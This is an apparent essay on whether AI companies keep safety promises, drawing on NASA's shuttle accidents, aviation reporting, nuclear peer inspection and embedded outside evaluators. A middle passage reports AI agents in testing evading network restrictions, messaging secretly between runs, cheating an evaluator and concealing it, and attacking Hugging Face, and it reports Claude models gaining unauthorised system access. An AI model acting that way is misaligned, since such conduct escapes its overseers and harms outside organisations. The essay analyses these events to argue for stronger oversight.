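| Anthropic: limits on military use | Contracts and possibly many other customers | Refused and went to court | Reputation | Fairly strong |
| Anthropic: slow the frontier | Outside scrutiny and at least six weeks | Took these steps alone | Security and reputation | Weak |
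| Anthropic: draft federal bill | Stricter enforcement against itself | Proposed a weaker bill, then asked for more | Compromise and distrust of the president | Counts slightly against |

Making a promise specific doesn't ensure that a company will keep it. OpenAI gave a percentage and a period for its computing pledge and still fell short. Anthropic's pledge to pause was more specific than anything in its mission, but the company could rewrite the pledge. Precise wording mainly helps outsiders notice when a company has broken a promise.

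A public red line seems to help more when somebody openly demands that the company cross it. Anthropic couldn't have accepted the Pentagon's terms without the public knowing what it had given up, whereas OpenAI's managers could deny chips to the Superalignment team without any public decision. But publicity wasn't enough to make Anthropic keep its pledge to pause, which it dropped openly.

The companies have been better at accepting a single delay than recurring costs. OpenAI paused training for weeks but didn't keep supplying its safety team or turning down advertising revenue. The Pentagon dispute is an exception, since Anthropic continues to lose military business. A company may find it easier to keep refusing one customer than to keep refusing its own product managers.

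What a rival stands to gain also matters. Anthropic refused military contracts even though OpenAI could win them instead. But if Anthropic had stopped training, OpenAI could have taken the lead in AI. Neither company has yet kept a promise when doing so would clearly have meant losing its place at the frontier. People who accept the argument for staying at the frontier would expect this, as would people who think the companies simply want to win.

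Eight decisions at two companies can't establish a rule, especially since patterns are easiest to see in hindsight. Anthropic will soon make another. Amodei has said he will extend the company's delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress on safety by January. If a competitor releases a better model in the meantime and Anthropic still waits, it will have made a sacrifice that neither company has clearly made before.

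## What safety-critical industries rely on besides good intentions

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its leaders knew they were risking a lot of business to keep a promise. Many disasters happen without anyone facing such a choice. Everyone involved wants a safe result, but small decisions that each look reasonable combine to create danger. The immune-system argument applies poorly to these disasters because there is no harmful plan for staff to recognise. Aviation and nuclear power also depend on conscientious staff, but they have added protections that still work when those staff are wrong.

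### How NASA got used to warning signs

Few employers have had a stronger sense of mission than NASA, the US space agency. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had feared this. In a conference call the evening before, they recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F (12°C). That was the seals' temperature on the coldest earlier flight, when an unusual amount of gas had leaked past one of them. NASA's managers thought the data were too weak to support that limit. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. One of them told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and the company withdrew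 its objection.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records and found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) disputed the widespread view that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to stay on schedule. Engineers first saw a damaged O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design didn't allow for any damage, so they studied the ring, calculated that it could survive worse, and formally accepted the risk. When they found damage again, they could compare it with damage that had done no harm, and each safe landing made it easier to accept the risk again. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept departures from their own standards because nothing bad has happened yet.

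On the evening of the conference call, Thiokol's engineers had a hard case to make because they were asking NASA to postpone the Challenger launch over a problem their own company had repeatedly certified as acceptable.

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. During the launch, a piece of foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Under NASA's specifications, no debris was supposed to hit the shuttle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which it had pictures. Managers had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The board wrote that engineers had to prove the shuttle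 was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. It concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

Dedicated staff may well have prevented other shuttle accidents, since Columbia's last flight was the program's 113th. But before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, some staff at NASA and Thiokol saw the danger and spoke up, and managers overruled them. Those managers believed in the mission just as much, wanted the astronauts to come home, and acted in good faith.

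### What aviation and nuclear power add

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what an air traffic controller had cleared them to do. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the way to the same airport and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

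Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of safety mistakes for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. The FAA had first tried to collect them itself, but people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA removes the names before sharing the report. The FAA normally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

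Some workplaces also let one worried person stop the work. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, in which every station must answer "go" and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. They also describe the cord that any Toyota assembly-line worker can pull to stop the factory, without punishment. The objector doesn't have to win an argument first, as Thiokol's engineers did because only their managers could speak for the company. NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about that dispute, so a launch poll couldn't help.

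After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their own plants. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, watch a plant's employees at work. The institute then rates the plant, and the rating affects what the owner pays for insurance. Rival companies have good reason to inspect each other strictly, since another meltdown anywhere could turn the public against all of them.

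Peer inspectors can still be too weak on their own. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant didn't change enough. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The commission could do this because it had legal power over the plant and no stake in the plant's electricity sales. It also stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country.

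Regulators fail too. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Even so, airline passengers don't have to depend only on how much Boeing's engineers care about them. The Columbia board recommended a similar safeguard at NASA, moving authority over technical standards to engineers who weren't responsible for the schedule or the budget.

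### Harms that no employee intended

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, and no person directed their individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarising findings by a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, report that the trouble had been growing since May. Agents in OpenAI's tests got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that should have been separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents were using, they built another within days of the tests restarting. Engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand how much it mattered until an audit in July.

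IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. This resembles the history of the O-rings, in which people noticed small anomalies and worked around them. If staff had investigated the early cases, found no serious harm and carried on, Vaughan's term would fit well. But two employees warned executives that monitoring was inadequate, so at least some people hadn't come to see the situation as normal.

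Anthropic had similar accidents despite its stronger reputation for safety. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. At that rate, roughly one in 35,000 records, a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect several such incidents, even though a person could watch tests for years without seeing one.

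Anthropic's staff didn't recognise these incidents until a rival's disclosure prompted them to search. Aviation's reporting system exists to spread such knowledge early, and AI companies would probably have benefited from hearing about OpenAI's unexplained traffic in May.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack, and the lawsuit could make companies either more careful or more secretive. He called the hack the predictable result of an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found. Anthropic's incidents support OpenAI on that point, though these companies may also share the culture Bonta describes. No court has ruled on his claims.

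Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knows of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If he is right, that is a serious failure by a company with OpenAI's mission, but it is also predictable when a company must report incidents to the same official who can sue it. The FAA had this problem with pilots and solved it by having NASA collect the reports. But the FAA's promise of leniency protects individuals who make honest mistakes, and an AI company that ignored a written warning could hardly expect the same treatment.

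### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned from the company around the start of October 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, he blamed its culture more than any particular rule. OpenAI follows what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, finds out what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. According to NDTV Profit, Robinson argued that this method inherently allows failures, which could become more serious as the systems become more capable.

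Suppose each launch has a 2% chance of causing a serious failure. The chance of at least one such failure is then 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, over 12 launches, and about 64% over 50. The 2% is invented, but any fixed risk adds up in this way. A company can accept that if a serious failure means a chatbot giving rude answers for a week, but not if the failure can't be reversed.

Robinson wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He thought OpenAI's staff were clever, worked hard and tried to make good choices. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin,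 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, a spokesperson said the company was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. The company did pause training that summer, but only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which is the order of events Robinson was complaining about.

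Some OpenAI staff were more receptive. Joshua Achiam wrote that Robinson was right about the main point, that AI companies haven't adopted enough professional safety engineering from other fields. He added that practices good enough for the models of 2025 no longer prevent serious incidents. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, regretted helping to popularise the term "iterative deployment" because it gave companies an excuse to ship products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon disagreed, calling the approach a massive success and arguing that if AI has become too dangerous to develop much further this way, people will have learned that through iterative deployment too.

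roon has a point about the past, since nobody could have predicted every way people would use or misuse a chatbot. Aviation also learned much of what it knows from crashes. But airlines had decades to learn, and even the worst crash left most of the world's aircraft flying. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give this as a reason for AI companies to act earlier than older industries did, because some harms from AI could be global or irreversible.

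Robinson's comparison also has a limit, which he recognised. Engineers understand reactors well enough to calculate what will make them safe, but Robinson told the podcaster Ezra Klein that alignment is a science problem and that "we don't know how" to solve it. Nuclear-style discipline could probably have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment, or at least led somebody to investigate the traffic in May. It wouldn't show whether a much more capable model could be trusted outside a test environment. Robinson therefore also wanted companies to develop new science before building such models.

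### How outsiders rate the companies

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the written safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%.

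The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score there was 20%, but a company could have scored 75% by combining the best existing practices. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who could veto a decision. Most companies also scored close to zero on plans for finding unforeseen risks, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic faced in the 2026 incidents.

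These scores rate what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. The researchers also had to use their own judgement on vague passages, and they scored Anthropic's framework before February 2026, when the company removed its pledge to pause training. NASA had detailed procedures and formal reviews before both shuttle accidents, and would probably have scored well on a test like this.

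The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also grades companies on what they do. For its AI Safety Index of July 2025, a panel of experts used 33 indicators in six areas and gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C, the two highest grades. But the panel judged the companies from outside, relying mostly on public information and the companies' own answers.

Evidence about daily habits inside AI companies is mostly anecdotal. Mowshowitz thinks, based on his conversations, that Anthropic's technical staff have a much greater sense of responsibility than people at other AI companies. But he has also encountered the belief there that Anthropic will muddle through because it is better at "operational excellence" than its rivals. A NASA manager could easily have felt the same after two dozen safe flights. An outsider would have to spend time inside the company to find out how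 common this belief is at Anthropic.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and the company announced its first arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove a few narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can complain publicly about a removal without revealing what was removed.

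Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and tell the public what they conclude from it. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what such evaluators could publish, CNA reported, so the terms METR obtained are a real concession. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

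Anthropic compared its plan to host six METR evaluators to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admitted that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that big banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or roughly 880 for each evaluator. Bank examiners also work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a launch.

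OpenAI's arrangements, announced a month later, are narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can choose what to investigate within that run.

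The fourth firm, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked like ordinary contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire is clearly not desperate for OpenAI's money, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

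Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such messages can reveal safety concerns. NASA's emails during Columbia's last flight, for example, showed that engineers were worried about the wing. Apollo must also tell OpenAI before it speaks substantively with any employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. Employees outside the approved group therefore can't count on the confidentiality given to pilots, who can report mistakes to NASA without their airlines finding out. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

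### Why three safeguards can fail together

Suppose a company has three safeguards against a dangerous launch, and each fails 20% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is

*0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008*

or 0.8%. Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from one shared cause, such as pressure from the same leaders. That cause arises in 10% of cases and defeats all three at once. In the other 90% of cases, each safeguard fails by itself about 11% of the time, which keeps its total at 20%. The chance that all three fail is then

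*0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101*

or about 10%. A disaster has become more than 12 times as likely, although anyone who tested the safeguards one at a time would find them exactly as good as before.

The same numbers show which improvements would help most.

| Change to the three safeguards | Chance that everything fails |
|---|---|
| None | 10.1% |
| Halve the failures that don't come from the shared cause | 10.0% |
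| Add a fourth safeguard that has the same weakness | 10.0% |
| Add an independent safeguard that fails half the time | 5.1% |
| Add an independent safeguard that fails 20% of the time | 2.0% |

A mediocre safeguard that doesn't depend on the company's leaders does far more good than another excellent one that does.

The protections offered by a mission, a committed staff and a board overlap a great deal. A mission can't stop a launch unless employees or directors act on it. The same executives explain the mission to the staff, approve the hiring, decide who learns about a project and brief the directors. A rival's new model puts pressure on everyone in the company at once, and the share price puts pressure on everyone who owns shares. If a model deceives its testers, the staff and the directors will both rely on the same false result.

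OpenAI's staff and directors disagreed in November 2023, so people inside one company don't always fail together. But the staff then forced the directors to reverse their decision, whereas the calculation assumes that any safeguard that works can stop the launch. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring were right about the danger, and the tests continued anyway.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators are more independent than its staff because METR employs them and they can publish what they find. They still depend on the company for access and can't halt a launch, so they protect the public only if someone with more power acts on their findings. A regulator with its own experts and the authority to stop a launch would share fewer weaknesses with the company, if it could run its own tests.
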